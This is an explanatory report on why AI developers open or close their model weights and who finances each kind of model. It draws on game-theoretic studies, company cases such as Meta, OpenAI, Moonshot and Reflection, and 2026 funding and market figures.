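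Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, accepts the first half of Ball's argument: he expects open-weight models to reduce the profit closed developers can reinvest and make it harder for them to raise money, which would slow progress towards the most powerful AI. He thinks this would benefit society by giving people more time to solve safety problems and leaving less power with a few companies. He rejects the prediction of communism and expects OpenAI and Anthropic to remain among the most valuable companies.

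Ball is right that some supporters of open models want the state to pay, including the backers of several public programmes described earlier. He says every advocate he has met eventually concedes this, but Stout and Coin Center favour private provision, so it is not true of the whole movement.

Spending so far gives little sign that closed developers are running out of customers. Total paid spending on OpenRouter grew 8.4-fold between early January and late November 2026, when closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of it. Even if they had accounted for all of it in January, their revenue there grew about sixfold. But growth has slowed since early October, and developers need enough revenue to cover training costs, which also keep rising.

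If closed developers had to cut back, progress would probably slow well before any government took over, because open-weight developers would also have fewer advances to copy. A government could then pay for training or leave it to the chip and cloud companies that profit from cheap models no matter who trains them.

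## Why companies open or close their models

Cheap open-weight models save customers money, but someone still has to pay for training. A company that publishes its weights can't charge everyone who uses them, so it must benefit in some other way. Keeping the weights private lets a company charge for every request, but it then has to pay for all the servers and win every customer itself. Economists have recently studied when each choice is more profitable.

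### Ways to profit from published weights

A developer can gain from an AI model it gives away in at least six ways:

- It can sell what people use with the model, as Nvidia does with chips and Amazon with rented servers.
- It can run the model for a fee. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, give the example of Alibaba, which publishes the weights of its Qwen models and charges companies to run them on its cloud.
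- It can do custom work, such as fine-tuning the model on a customer's documents and maintaining the result.
- It can build a reputation. People who try the free model may later buy something else from its developer, and their improvements make the model better known. By August 2026 outsiders had published more than 150,000 variants of Qwen models.
- It can recruit more easily, because many researchers want to work on something their peers can see and use.
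- It can weaken a rival, which cannot charge much for an AI model if a similar one is free.

Hosting is the most direct source of income, but under a permissive licence rivals can host the model too and charge less. Moonshot and Meta therefore require large hosts to sign a separate agreement. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, explains that developers do this to get a share of the hosts' revenue. For example, if a host sells $100 million of access a year and passes on 15%, the developer earns $15 million without buying servers. Under the MIT or Apache licence, it would have no right to that money.

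Releasing a model to weaken a rival is worthwhile only for some companies. Suppose a release costs $200 million and lowers the price of similar AI by 30%. A company that would otherwise spend $1 billion a year on AI saves $300 million in the first year. A company that would spend $100 million saves only $30 million, so it should let someone else pay for the release. Every other buyer also gets the lower price, including competitors of the company that paid for the release.

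### A game between a developer and a specialist

Qiu and colleagues use a mathematical game to study when a developer would open its AI model. The other player is a specialist company that adapts the model to a particular field or task. The two companies agree on how to divide the revenue, the developer decides how open to make the model, and the specialist decides how much to improve it.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
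|---|---|---|
| ω | Openness, from just above 0 (closed) to 1 (everything public, with no limits on use) | Near 0, 0.5 or 1 |
| α₀ | Base performance, before the specialist improves the model | 0.1 (weak) or 1 (strong) |
| α₁ | Final performance, which also equals the product's revenue | Depends on the specialist |
| δ | Revenue share: the part of the revenue that a closed developer receives | 0.5 |
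| ε | Reputational gain: the indirect benefit of full openness, per unit of final performance | 0.3 |
| c | Operating cost, per unit of final performance | 0.1 |

The two payoffs are:

Developer: (εω + δ(1 − ω))α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω)

Specialist: (1 − δ(1 − ω))α₁ − (α₁ − α₀)²/ω − cα₁ω

Openness increases what the developer earns from reputation but reduces what it earns from its revenue share. Releasing the model costs the developer α₀ω, which is higher for a stronger or more open model. The developer also bears the cost of running the model, but openness shifts this cost to the specialist. Qiu and colleagues subtract a penalty if the developer falls short of a legal standard of openness, which the example sets at zero.

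The specialist keeps the rest of the revenue and pays to improve the model, which is very expensive when access is limited. It does best by raising performance to α₀ + ω(1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω)/2. If the weak model is fully open, for instance, the specialist raises the model's performance from 0.1 to 0.55. The developer then gains 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.165 in reputation and pays 0.1 for the release, which leaves 0.065. If the model is closed, the developer gets half of 0.1 in revenue and pays 0.01 to run it, which leaves 0.04.

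| Base model | Openness | Final performance | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Near zero | 0.10 | 0.040 | 0.05 |
| Weak | Half | 0.28 | 0.046 | 0.13 |
| Weak | Full | 0.55 | 0.065 | 0.29 |
| Strong | Near zero | 1.00 | 0.400 | 0.50 |
| Strong | Half | 1.18 | −0.089 | 0.76 |
| Strong | Full | 1.45 | −0.565 | 1.10 |

The developer should open the weak model and close the strong one. A specialist with full access adds 0.45 to the performance of either model, which makes the weak one more than five times as good, but the strong one was already good enough to sell. With these values, the developer should switch from opening to closing once base performance reaches about 0.12.

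This result depends heavily on the cost of releasing the model. Qiu and colleagues mean this cost to cover documentation and managing safety risks, and they assume it rises in step with base performance. For the fully open strong model it comes to 1, or 69% of the product's revenue, which seems far too high for this work. Without this cost, the developer would earn 0.435 by opening the strong model and 0.4 by closing it. Closing is the better choice only if the release costs more than 3.5% of what they assume.

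The example also fixes the revenue share at one half, but in the full game the two companies bargain over it. That bargaining, or a smaller reputational gain, can change the developer's choice. Qiu and colleagues describe a case with a weak model, a reputational gain of 0.1 and an operating cost of 0.05. The companies agree on a share of 0.53, and the developer keeps the model closed. If a law imposes a penalty of 0.05 on any model with openness below 0.6, the developer opens the model to 0.6 and negotiates a share of 0.97. Its payoff rises from 0.048 to 0.058, and the specialist's from 0.048 to 0.109.

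Regulation cannot help both companies in this way when the base model is strong. At best it moves value from the developer to the specialist, and a very strict rule may achieve nothing. In the fixed-share example, no penalty would make the developer fully open the strong model. If the penalty exceeded 0.4, the developer would earn more by not releasing the model at all.

Qiu and colleagues compared their theory with 15 AI models and found that developers kept more components of the better models private. The three models with no closed components scored below 900 in a public ranking, while Gemini scored 1,380 with 92% of its components closed. These results are only weak evidence that developers of better models withhold the weights. Anyone could download Llama 3's weights, yet the measure counted 80% of its components as closed, compared with 82% for GPT-4, and Llama 3 scored slightly higher.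 Developers of closed models also tended to have more money, which could explain why their models were better.

### Harvest, Defend and Dominate

The developer in this game does not risk losing its customer to a newer AI model. Xu and colleagues study that risk in a two-period game, in a paper revised in November 2026. In the first period, an established developer chooses a high or low fee and decides how open to make its model. A specialist then adapts the model for its users. In the second period, a rival offers an equally capable model at the low fee, and the specialist chooses between the two.

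Openness helps the established developer at first, because the specialist can adapt the model more cheaply and so pays for more use. But it also helps the rival, because the specialist can reuse some of the published tools and information after switching. Experience with the established developer's model makes switching less attractive, because the specialist's staff learn a model's strengths and faults by working with it, and in the main version of the game this knowledge is useless with another model.

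If the specialist stays, reaching quality Q in the second period costs it

cQ²/((1 + kQ₁)(1 + η₂)).

If it switches, the cost is

cQ²/((1 + η₁)(1 + η₂)).

Here c sets the general cost of adaptation, Q₁ is the quality the specialist reached in the first period, and k is how much it learned from each unit of use. η₁ is the established developer's openness in the first period, and η₂ is the openness of the chosen model in the second. Both developers open their models fully in the second period, because there is no later period in which a rival could benefit. The established developer also matches the rival's low fee, so the specialist stays with it if kQ₁ is at least η₁.

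The established developer then has three strategies worth considering:

- Harvest means charging the high fee, opening fully and letting the customer leave in the second period.
- Defend means charging the high fee but limiting openness enough to keep the customer.
- Dominate means charging the low fee, so that the specialist uses the model heavily and learns enough to stay even though the model is more open.

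The following figures come from applying Xu and colleagues' formulas to the values in their main example. The fee is 2.5 or 0.5, and openness can be at most 1.5.

| Learning (k) | Best strategy | First fee | First-period openness | Quality, first period | Quality, second period | Developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.13 | 14.06, with the rival | 7.81 |
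| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 7.50 | 7.92 |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.42 | 13.55 | 9.49 |

Openness therefore falls and then rises as learning gets stronger. When learning is weak, the developer would lose too much in current sales by keeping the customer. When it is somewhat stronger, the developer can keep the customer just by limiting openness. When it is very strong, the developer earns more by encouraging heavy use from the start.

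A law that requires full openness can backfire when the developer would otherwise choose Dominate, an outcome Xu and colleagues call an "openness trap". At a k of 0.26, the law raises openness only from 1.41 to 1.5, but that is enough to make the customer leave in the second period. The developer no longer gains from building loyalty, so it raises its first fee from 0.5 to 2.5. The specialist then does less adaptation, and quality falls by 42% in the first period. Quality rises by 4% in the second period because the rival's model is easier to adapt. Total welfare (all the companies' profits plus the benefit to users) falls by 3%.

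In this example, the trap occurs only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the upper limit of the paper's range. When k is 0.20, the developer would choose Defend without the law, and the law makes total welfare more than two and a half times as large. The trap can also disappear when some of the specialist's experience carries over to the rival's model.

A subsidy for using AI can fail for a similar reason. In Xu and colleagues' example, the government pays 0.5 towards each unit of use, and the low fee is 0.8. If k is 0.185, the developer chooses Dominate without the subsidy. The subsidy increases use, which makes the high fee more attractive, so the developer switches to Defend and charges 2.5. The specialist then pays 2.0 after the subsidy, instead of 0.8 without it, for a less open model. Quality falls by about 40% in the first period and 5% in the second.

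This too happens only in a small range of k, from about 0.180 to 0.187. When k is between about 0.050 and 0.066, the subsidy makes the developer switch from Defend to Harvest, which benefits both developers, the specialist and the users, before counting government spending. At other values of k, the developer keeps its strategy and its fee, so the subsidy makes the AI model cheaper to use, as intended.

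An openness law could do more harm than the game implies, because the basic ability of AI models is fixed in the game. In the Dominate example, the law cuts the developer's profit from 9.49 to 7.81. A real developer that expected to earn less might spend less on training its next model.

The game also has no independent inference providers. The established developer collects its fee however open its model is, as if nobody else could run the published weights for customers. This assumption roughly fits a licence that makes large hosts share their revenue, but not the MIT licence.

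Because the game leaves out independent hosts, it doesn't easily explain why so many developers stay closed. It predicts full openness when customers learn little that ties them to one AI model. Vercel's customers, who switch models easily, appear to be in that position. Yet Anthropic, which earns the most from them, keeps Claude's weights private. One likely reason is that other hosts would immediately offer Claude for less if Anthropic published the weights.

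### Meta's changes of policy

Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025. On 8 April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, a closed model that people could use only in Meta's own apps or through an API. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a small open-weight model with 30 billion weights. On 12 October it introduced Muse Wonder, a stronger closed model. Three days later it published the weights of a version of Muse Spark. That version has 816 billion weights, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

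Xu and colleagues also examine a developer that owns the application built on its AI model. They find that such a developer has no reason to limit openness, because its own application will not leave for a rival. This may help explain Llama's openness. Meta used Llama in its own apps and could benefit from outsiders' improvements without putting a large API business at risk. Once Meta began selling access to Muse Spark, it had outside customers to lose. The timing of Meta's change fits this explanation but doesn't prove that Meta reasoned this way.

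The October release is closer to what Qiu and colleagues predict. By then Meta had a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and anyone could already download some models that were better than Muse Spark. Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on a coding test and Kimi K3 scored 85 (Riley, 2026, *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*). GLM-5.3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 also did better than Muse Spark Open. Customers could get a better coding model for free, so Meta could not have charged much for access to Muse Spark and gave up relatively little by publishing its weights. Meta also gained the title of best American open-weight model, at least until Amazon released Ergo in December.

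Meta kept a way to earn revenue from the model. Companies can use it for free in their own software, but a company that sells access to it and has made more than $20 million in gross revenue over 12 months needs a separate agreement. Products must carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label. Lambert points out that the terms also cover the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether other developers can safely train on those outputs. He considers such a complicated licence an unnecessary risk for a company trying to win back users, but expects many people to ignore the terms.

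Seven outside companies, including Together AI and Groq, offered the model through their own platforms from the first day. This lets Meta reach more customers without running all the servers, and perhaps collect a share of the larger hosts' sales. Meta restricted access while the model was new and opened it later, as a developer does under Defend in the two-period game. But Meta did so because it had a better product to sell, whereas the developer in the game opens up because there is no later period to worry about.

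### OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence in August 2025. The model was generally weaker than OpenAI's best closed models, which again fits Qiu and colleagues' prediction. OpenAI cannot require hosts to pay it under this licence, so it has to gain in other ways. For example, a hospital that cannot send patient data to an outside API would not have bought ChatGPT for that work. If the hospital uses gpt-oss instead, OpenAI loses no sale and may gain a customer for other tasks.

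Giving away a weaker AI model also makes it harder for a smaller developer to sell one of similar quality. OpenAI can accept losing sales of its weaker model because it earns most of its money from better ones. Neither game includes a developer with several models of different quality, so neither can show how much a free model reduces sales of the paid ones. The risk to those sales grows as the free model improves, so OpenAI has a reason to keep its paid models clearly better.

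### Moonshot's shortage of computing power

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which was close to the best American models when it came out. This seems to contradict the prediction that developers close their strong models. Moonshot published the weights largely because it was short of chips.

Three days after unveiling its K3 model in July 2026, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it lacked the computing power to serve them, Scientific American reported. It still planned to publish the model's weights by the end of the month. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, said that publishing the weights lets Moonshot benefit from computers that other companies have already paid for. Chan thinks American export controls on chips make open weights more attractive to Chinese developers but do not fully explain the choice.

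Suppose a developer has enough chips to serve $10 million of demand a month, but customers want $30 million. If it stays closed, it earns $10 million and the other customers go to rivals. If it publishes the weights, outside hosts can serve those customers, and a 15% share of the hosts' sales would bring the developer another $3 million. It would still earn $10 million from its own servers as long as enough customers were waiting to fill them. With enough chips to serve everyone, it could earn $30 million by staying closed, so publishing the weights could cost it up to $17 million a month. A better chip supply would therefore give Moonshot a reason to become less open.

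Qiu and colleagues' formulas show the same effect if the shortage is treated as a high operating cost. For the strong model in the earlier example, an operating cost of 0.1 makes full openness worthwhile only if the release costs less than 0.035. An operating cost of 0.5 raises that limit more than tenfold, to 0.375. A developer with high serving costs can therefore benefit from opening even a strong model, as long as the release itself does not cost too much.

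Moonshot earns money from its API and from subscriptions, and can keep selling both after other companies start hosting its models. It protects some of this income through its licence and by selling Kimi K3.1 Pro only through its own API for 12 days before publishing the weights. Customers bought K3 even though it cost far more per token than DeepSeek's models.

Charging high prices while releasing open weights looks like Harvest, in which a developer earns what it can before customers move on. DeepSeek's low prices look more like Dominate. But Xu and colleagues warn against inferring a company's strategy from its prices and openness alone. DeepSeek may simply have lower costs, and some of customers' spending on K3 goes to other hosts.

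### Safety and conviction

Both games leave out harm to others and assume that developers care only about profit. Qiu and colleagues include the developer's spending on managing safety risks, but not the damage if it manages them badly. In their game, a developer that skips safety tests therefore spends less on a release and has more reason to publish its weights. This is worrying because few developers of open-weight models follow recommended testing methods.

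A company that closes its best AI model for profit can also cite safety as the reason. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said the company would generally not publish its strongest models because of concerns about safety and capabilities, according to IT之家's *Meta首席AI官汪滔：不会开源最强模型，但会继续发布优秀开源模型* (2026). The Chinese technology site contrasted this with a statement five weeks earlier by Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, who called it extremely dangerous for competitors to train more advanced models and not release them.

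A company's motives are easier to judge when it has to give something up for safety. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before publishing the weights, and Lambert estimates that this training lowered the model's score on a general index by one point. Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. Both companies seem to have given up a little for safety, but neither case shows whether they would give up a large part of their revenue for it.

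Political and moral beliefs may also influence developers. Meta says its release is part of giving everyone access to advanced AI, including at home. China's president, Xi Jinping, called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at a conference in Shanghai in 2026, which probably makes it easier for Chinese companies to defend giving their work away. An economist could count such approval as part of the reputational gain, but if every belief counts as a gain, the theory can explain any release after the fact and predicts very little.

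Ai2 is the clearest exception to these theories, because open research is part of its purpose and grants pay for much of its work. A company with similar beliefs would have to find investors who accept the lower revenue.

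## Who finances each kind of model and what they gain

Investors have put far more money into closed developers than into startups that publish weights. OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $217 billion in the first half of 2026, while Reflection, the American open-weight developer, has raised about $4.6 billion since it began in 2024. But these figures exclude Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta and Nvidia, which pay for open-weight models out of profits from other businesses.

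### Rounds and listings

Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* cited the data company PitchBook for the claim that OpenAI and Anthropic received over 60% of the venture money committed to American startups in that half-year. PitchBook's published totals imply a lower share. PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026) reports that startups received $412.7 billion, of which $355.9 billion went to AI companies. GamesBeat's *AI fundings double VC deal value to $267.2B in Q1* lists first-quarter rounds of $122 billion for OpenAI and $30 billion for Anthropic. Anthropic raised another $65 billion in the second quarter, including $15 billion that investors had promised earlier. Together, the three rounds make up 53% of all venture money and 61% of the money for AI companies, so Axios may have confused the two shares.

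Much of this venture money came from outside venture funds. American funds raised $108.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, while startups took in $515.8 billion, according to NVCA (2026), the venture capital industry's trade association. Funds can also spend money they raised in earlier years, but the largest rounds relied on strategic investors. Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese group SoftBank pledged most of OpenAI's $122 billion round.

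| Company | Main business | Date | Raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Closed models | First quarter of 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion |
| Anthropic | Closed models | Second quarter of 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion |
| Anthropic (stock market listing) | Closed models | November 2026 | $81 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| Mistral | Open-weight and closed models | September 2025 | €1.7 billion | €11.7 billion |
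| Reflection | Open-weight models | October 2025 | $2 billion | $8 billion |
| Reflection | Open-weight models | Early 2026 | About $2.5 billion | $25 billion before the new money |
| Fireworks | Inference provider | July 2026 | $1.5 billion | $17.5 billion |

A valuation is the price of one share in the latest round multiplied by the number of shares. PitchBook-NVCA warn that it can mislead, because some investors in the same round may have paid less.

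Chinese open-weight developers have raised much smaller sums. When they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, Zhipu raised about $560 million and MiniMax about $620 million. DeepSeek started with money from its founder's hedge fund, High-Flyer. Moonshot's valuation rose from $2.5 billion in early 2024 to $20 billion in May 2026, according to Wing VC. The firm also mentioned reports of another Moonshot funding round before a Hong Kong listing.

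Investors valued Moonshot at around 100 times its annualised revenue, which was about $200 million this spring. Anthropic's $965 billion valuation was about 21 times its reported revenue of $47 billion. Moonshot's higher multiple suggests that publishing weights need not deter investors, but it doesn't show that they prefer open weights, because small companies that grow quickly often get high multiples.

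Inference providers have also become valuable. Fireworks was worth $4 billion in late 2025 and more than four times that in July 2026. About 95% of the tokens it processes go through models fine-tuned from open weights. Its rival Together, which runs only open-weight models, raised money at a valuation of $8.3 billion. Some investors who want to profit from open weights therefore buy shares in companies that run the models but don't have to pay to train them.

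### Reflection's money and its first model

Two former Google DeepMind researchers, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, founded Reflection in early 2024 to build AI agents that write software. In March 2025 the company announced that it had raised $130 million from investors including the venture firms Sequoia and Lightspeed, at a valuation of about $545 million, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. Nvidia led a $2 billion round that October, when Reflection began to present itself as America's answer to DeepSeek.

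Accounts of the next round differ. FutureSearch dates it to March 2026 and puts it at roughly $2.5 billion. Riley (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly in early talks to buy, acquihire or invest more*, cites Laskin's statement in April that the round had closed at $25 billion "pre-money", meaning before the new investment. Adding FutureSearch's amount would bring the valuation to about $27.5 billion. Forlini (2026), in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*, gives $25 billion simply as the company's valuation. Either way, the valuation had roughly tripled in about six months, before Reflection had released an open-weight model.

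Investors were betting partly on customers who will not use Chinese models. Olson (2026), in *Nvidia-backed startup Reflection is set to shake up AI race*, gives banks and the Pentagon as examples. Reflection wants to sell these customers an "AI factory" that combines its models with the customer's own data and computing power. It has agreements with the US Departments of Energy and War and the South Korean group Shinsegae. FutureSearch describes these agreements as memoranda without prices, so they may bring in a lot of money or none.

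Most of Reflection's known spending is on computing. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* reported that Reflection would pay SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, $150 million a month from July 2026 through 2029, or $6.3 billion over 42 months. But after the first three months either company can end the contract with 90 days' notice, so Reflection's firm commitment was only about $900 million. Reflection also risks losing the chips, because SpaceXAI could end the contract and rent them to a richer customer.

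All the money Reflection has raised would cover this rent for about 30 months if it spent nothing else. It has also agreed to buy $1 billion of capacity from the cloud company Nebius, and it employs around 230 people.

Nvidia has invested $800 million in Reflection, about a sixth of the total. That would pay a little over five months of the SpaceXAI rent. SpaceX had already bought the chips from Nvidia, so the rent doesn't go straight back to Nvidia, but it gives SpaceX a reason to buy more. Axios noted that the largest AI companies are increasingly one another's investors, suppliers and customers. This makes demand harder to judge, because some customers can afford the chips only while the supplier or other investors keep funding them.

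Reflection announced its first open-weight model, Beam, on 5 October 2026. On 16 October it published the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, along with the recipes for the later stages of training (Deutscher, 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes*). Beam has 501 billion weights. In the company's own tests it did about as well as GLM-5.2, which Zhipu had already replaced with GLM-5.3. Reflection also said Beam was three to four times as efficient as other Western open-weight models, which would matter to customers who rule out Chinese ones.

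Beam did less well in outside tests. FutureSearch reported that it came 11th of the 12 open-weight models on an index by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. FutureSearch gives Beam's score as 18, but also says Beam was 16 points behind a leader that scored 46, which would make its score 30. Either score is far below the leader's.

The market for American open-weight models had also become more crowded. Meta published Muse Spark Open the day before Beam's weights came out, and Amazon followed with Ergo in December. Both companies can pay for training with money from their other businesses, while Reflection has to go back to investors each time it runs short of cash.

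FutureSearch's median forecast for Reflection's annualised revenue at the end of 2027 is $35 million, with a range from $1 million to $350 million. Even the top of that range is less than a fifth of what Reflection would pay SpaceXAI in a year. The forecast is one company's judgement about a startup with very little sales history, but it shows how much Reflection depends on new investment.

Nvidia may provide that investment. In October the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was in talks to put more money into Reflection, buy it, or hire its staff and license its technology, according to Riley. Hiring the staff and licensing the technology would probably avoid a long regulatory review. Reuters' *Nvidia in talks to invest further in Reflection AI or buy it* (2026) described the talks as early.

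An ordinary investor would need Reflection to become profitable or find a buyer, but Nvidia could gain even if Reflection always lost money, because Reflection's models could lead customers to buy more Nvidia chips. Suppose Nvidia paid $27.5 billion for the company and makes 70 cents of gross profit on each dollar of chip sales. It would recover the price if the models led to about $39 billion of extra chip sales over the years, before counting the cost of training more models.

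### How $100 of spending divides

The venture investor Wing VC collected estimates of AI companies' gross margins, the share of revenue left after the cost of running the model but before the cost of training and most staff. The research firm SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's gross margin on its API above 80%. The investor Tomasz Tunguz put the margin at about 45% for Together and 40% for Groq, which both run open-weight models. These are outsiders' estimates, not audited accounts.

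The table applies margins of 80% and 45% to a customer who spends $100 on a closed model. It assumes that an open-weight model needs the same computing for the same work.

| | Closed model | Open-weight model, same work | Open-weight model, same spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | $100 | $36 | $100 |
| Developer's gross profit | $80 | $0 | $0 |
| Inference provider's gross profit | None | $16 | $45 |
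| Computing and other running costs | $20 | $20 | $55 |
| Amount of work | 1 | 1 | 2.75 |

If the customer only wants the same work done, most of the developer's profit becomes a saving for the customer. The inference provider makes $16, and the companies that supply chips, servers and power earn no more than before. Those suppliers gain if the customer uses the savings to buy more AI. A customer who still spends $100 gets 2.75 times as much work and pays for 2.75 times as much computing.

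Wing VC estimates that open weights could move about $90 billion a year from developers to computing and inference companies by 2030. It multiplies the 35-point difference in margins by a forecast market of $250 billion, which assumes that total spending stays the same as prices fall. If customers instead bought the same amount of work at lower prices, the market would shrink to about $91 billion, and no company would earn the difference. OpenRouter's customers bought much more AI in 2026 as average prices fell, but Wing VC's estimate depends on the rest of the market doing the same.

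The assumption that open and closed models use equal amounts of computing is also doubtful. In tests by Artificial Analysis, the open-weight model Kimi K3 produced more than twice as many tokens as the typical model. It cost $0.94 per task, compared with $0.55 for GPT-5.6 Terra, OpenAI's cheaper closed model. An inefficient open-weight model brings chip makers more business but may not save customers money.

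The developer receives nothing under a permissive licence. If the licence instead gave it 15% of a large host's sales, it would receive about $5 of the $36. That is a small fraction of what a closed developer makes on the same work, and the open developer would still have to pay for training.

### Who gains and loses when models get cheaper

Shareholders in closed developers have the most to lose, because much of these companies' value comes from expected profits on future sales. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, pointed out that Anthropic has committed to buying very large amounts of computing, while its customers can leave at any time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put these commitments at roughly $800 billion and the company's cash at $131 billion. That cash and the $81 billion from its listing could cover little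 more than a quarter of the commitments. The rest has to come from future revenue or more investors.

Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that an early investor in Anthropic called customers' growing awareness of their spending on Claude a risk worth monitoring. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, told Axios that the danger of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating".

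PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) gives a less worrying account. It argues that a lead on benchmarks lasts only six to 12 months, but that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has become part of how companies build software and check that they follow the rules. A new model does not replace those processes. This is a good reason to expect customers to leave slowly, though the rapid growth in the use of open-weight models at Databricks suggests that large companies can move some of their work within months.

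Chip makers gain if cheaper models lead people to use AI more. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* suggests that Nvidia's cheap open-weight models could put pressure on Anthropic's prices. Nvidia develops its own Nemotron models and has formed the Nemotron Coalition to build open-weight models with other companies. In September 2026 it agreed to pay $12.9 billion for Hugging Face, where many developers publish their models' weights.

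Nvidia also benefits from having many customers. The investor Gavin Baker, quoted by Wing VC, fears that two or three developers could end up making margins of 90% on running their models. As the main buyers of chips, data centres and electricity, they could then largely set the prices. OpenAI and Anthropic have already reduced their dependence on Nvidia. OpenAI is designing its own chips with Broadcom, and Anthropic has contracted for up to a million of Google's chips. Inference providers and smaller developers are less able to do this. But Nvidia also owns shares in OpenAI, which would lose value if cheap models hurt closed developers badly.

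Cloud companies are in a similar position because they can rent out the same servers whichever model a customer chooses. Many customers cannot run the largest open-weight models themselves; Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips working together to serve Kimi K3. The risk for a cloud company is that a large customer cannot pay. Oracle has $638 billion of contracted future revenue, including a very large agreement with OpenAI. If OpenAI could not pay, Oracle would have to find other tenants for data centres it had borrowed to build.

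Each strong open-weight release gives inference providers something new to sell, but it gives their competitors the same model. About twenty companies ran Kimi K2.6 soon after its weights came out. A provider can keep its margin only by running models more cheaply than the others or by adding services such as fine-tuning. Its investors also depend on developers they do not control, since the provider would have less to sell if Moonshot and Zhipu stopped publishing weights.

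Companies that build applications save money immediately when they switch from a closed model to a cheaper open-weight one. Suppose an app charges $20 a month and spends $8 of it on a closed model. At the prices in the example above, an open-weight model would reduce that cost to about $3 and add $5 of profit. But competitors can switch too, and if they lower their prices, the saving goes to users. An application company's shareholders therefore gain most if it has something competitors cannot easily copy, such as its own data or a large customer base.

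### Investors who signed the July letter

The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz signed the open letter supporting open weights. It owns shares in Mistral and Thinking Machines, which publish weights, and in many companies that buy AI. It also owns shares in OpenAI, a closed developer. Axios thinks the firm, like Microsoft and Meta, probably sees open models as a way to increase demand. If models became much cheaper, the firm would lose some money on OpenAI but could make it back on its other investments.

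The large technology companies that signed have mixed holdings too. Microsoft organised the letter although it is one of OpenAI's biggest shareholders. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, yet both signed the letter, which Anthropic refused to sign. The three companies presumably expect to earn more from a growing market for computing than they lose on those shares, or they doubt that open weights will hurt closed developers much.

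These holdings make it hard to guess an investor's opinion from a single stake. Sequoia's essay on American open models treats distillation as an important reason for China's success. The firm's advice to build stronger American open-weight models may be sound, but following it would also raise the value of its shares in Reflection.

### Whether open weights reduce investment in training

Ball and Lambert expect cheap open-weight models to leave closed developers with less money for training, because profits will shrink and investors will become more cautious. Supporters of open weights reply that cheaper models increase demand for computing, so money will continue to flow into AI.

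DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, reducing its market value by nearly $600 billion, as investors feared that developers would need fewer chips if a Chinese company could build such a good model cheaply. Axios' venture capital columnist suggested that R1 might be an "extinction-level event" for venture firms that had bet everything on the leading developers.

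The predicted collapse did not happen. According to PitchBook-NVCA, American AI companies raised $115.8 billion of venture money in 2024, $209 billion in 2025 and $355.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Without OpenAI and Anthropic, the 2026 total would be $139 billion. The Axios columnist later acknowledged that both companies had released much more powerful models and greatly increased their revenue.

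These figures rule out a large fall in investment after R1, but not a smaller effect. Investors might have put in even more if R1's weights had stayed private. The totals also cover all AI companies, including ones that never train a large model.

Kimi K3 was a harder test because it came closer to the best closed models. About two weeks after Kimi K3 launched in July 2026, SpaceX's shares were 49% below their peak and 15% below their listing price. SpaceX owns xAI, a developer of closed models, and Axios saw the fall as a bad sign for OpenAI and Anthropic. But SpaceX also makes rockets and satellites, so its share price is a poor measure of what investors thought of closed models.

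Venture investment in the United States fell from about $145 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $98 billion in the third. That drop of about $47 billion was smaller than Anthropic's $65 billion round in the second quarter, so it could easily have happened without K3. By then OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to raise money on the stock market instead.

Anthropic's listing in November is better evidence. The company sold 980 million shares, up from a planned 825 million, at $83 each, above its expected range of $70 to $78 (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). This valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, more than 50% above its valuation before K3. The shares ended their first day at just over $97, although American stock indexes had hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Investors evidently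 did not think Moonshot's free weights had ruined Anthropic's business.

Some investors stayed away. Will Hobbs of the investment firm Brooks Macdonald told Krudy that the valuation was too high given the "many unknowns surrounding moats", meaning whatever protects a company from competitors. A good first day is also little evidence that weaker developers could attract investors, because Anthropic had the highest-scoring model and could still offer something that nobody could download. A closed developer whose best model is no better than Kimi K3.1 Pro has much less to offer. Open weights may therefore discourage investment in new or trailing closed developers while the leaders raise as much as they want, which would leave fewer leading developers.

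There is good evidence that demand for computing keeps growing, but it doesn't show how much of that demand comes from open-weight models. Wing VC cites about $725 billion of planned capital spending by the largest cloud companies in 2026, up 77% on the year before. The companies had made most of these plans before K3 appeared, and OpenAI and Anthropic are among the biggest customers for the new data centres.

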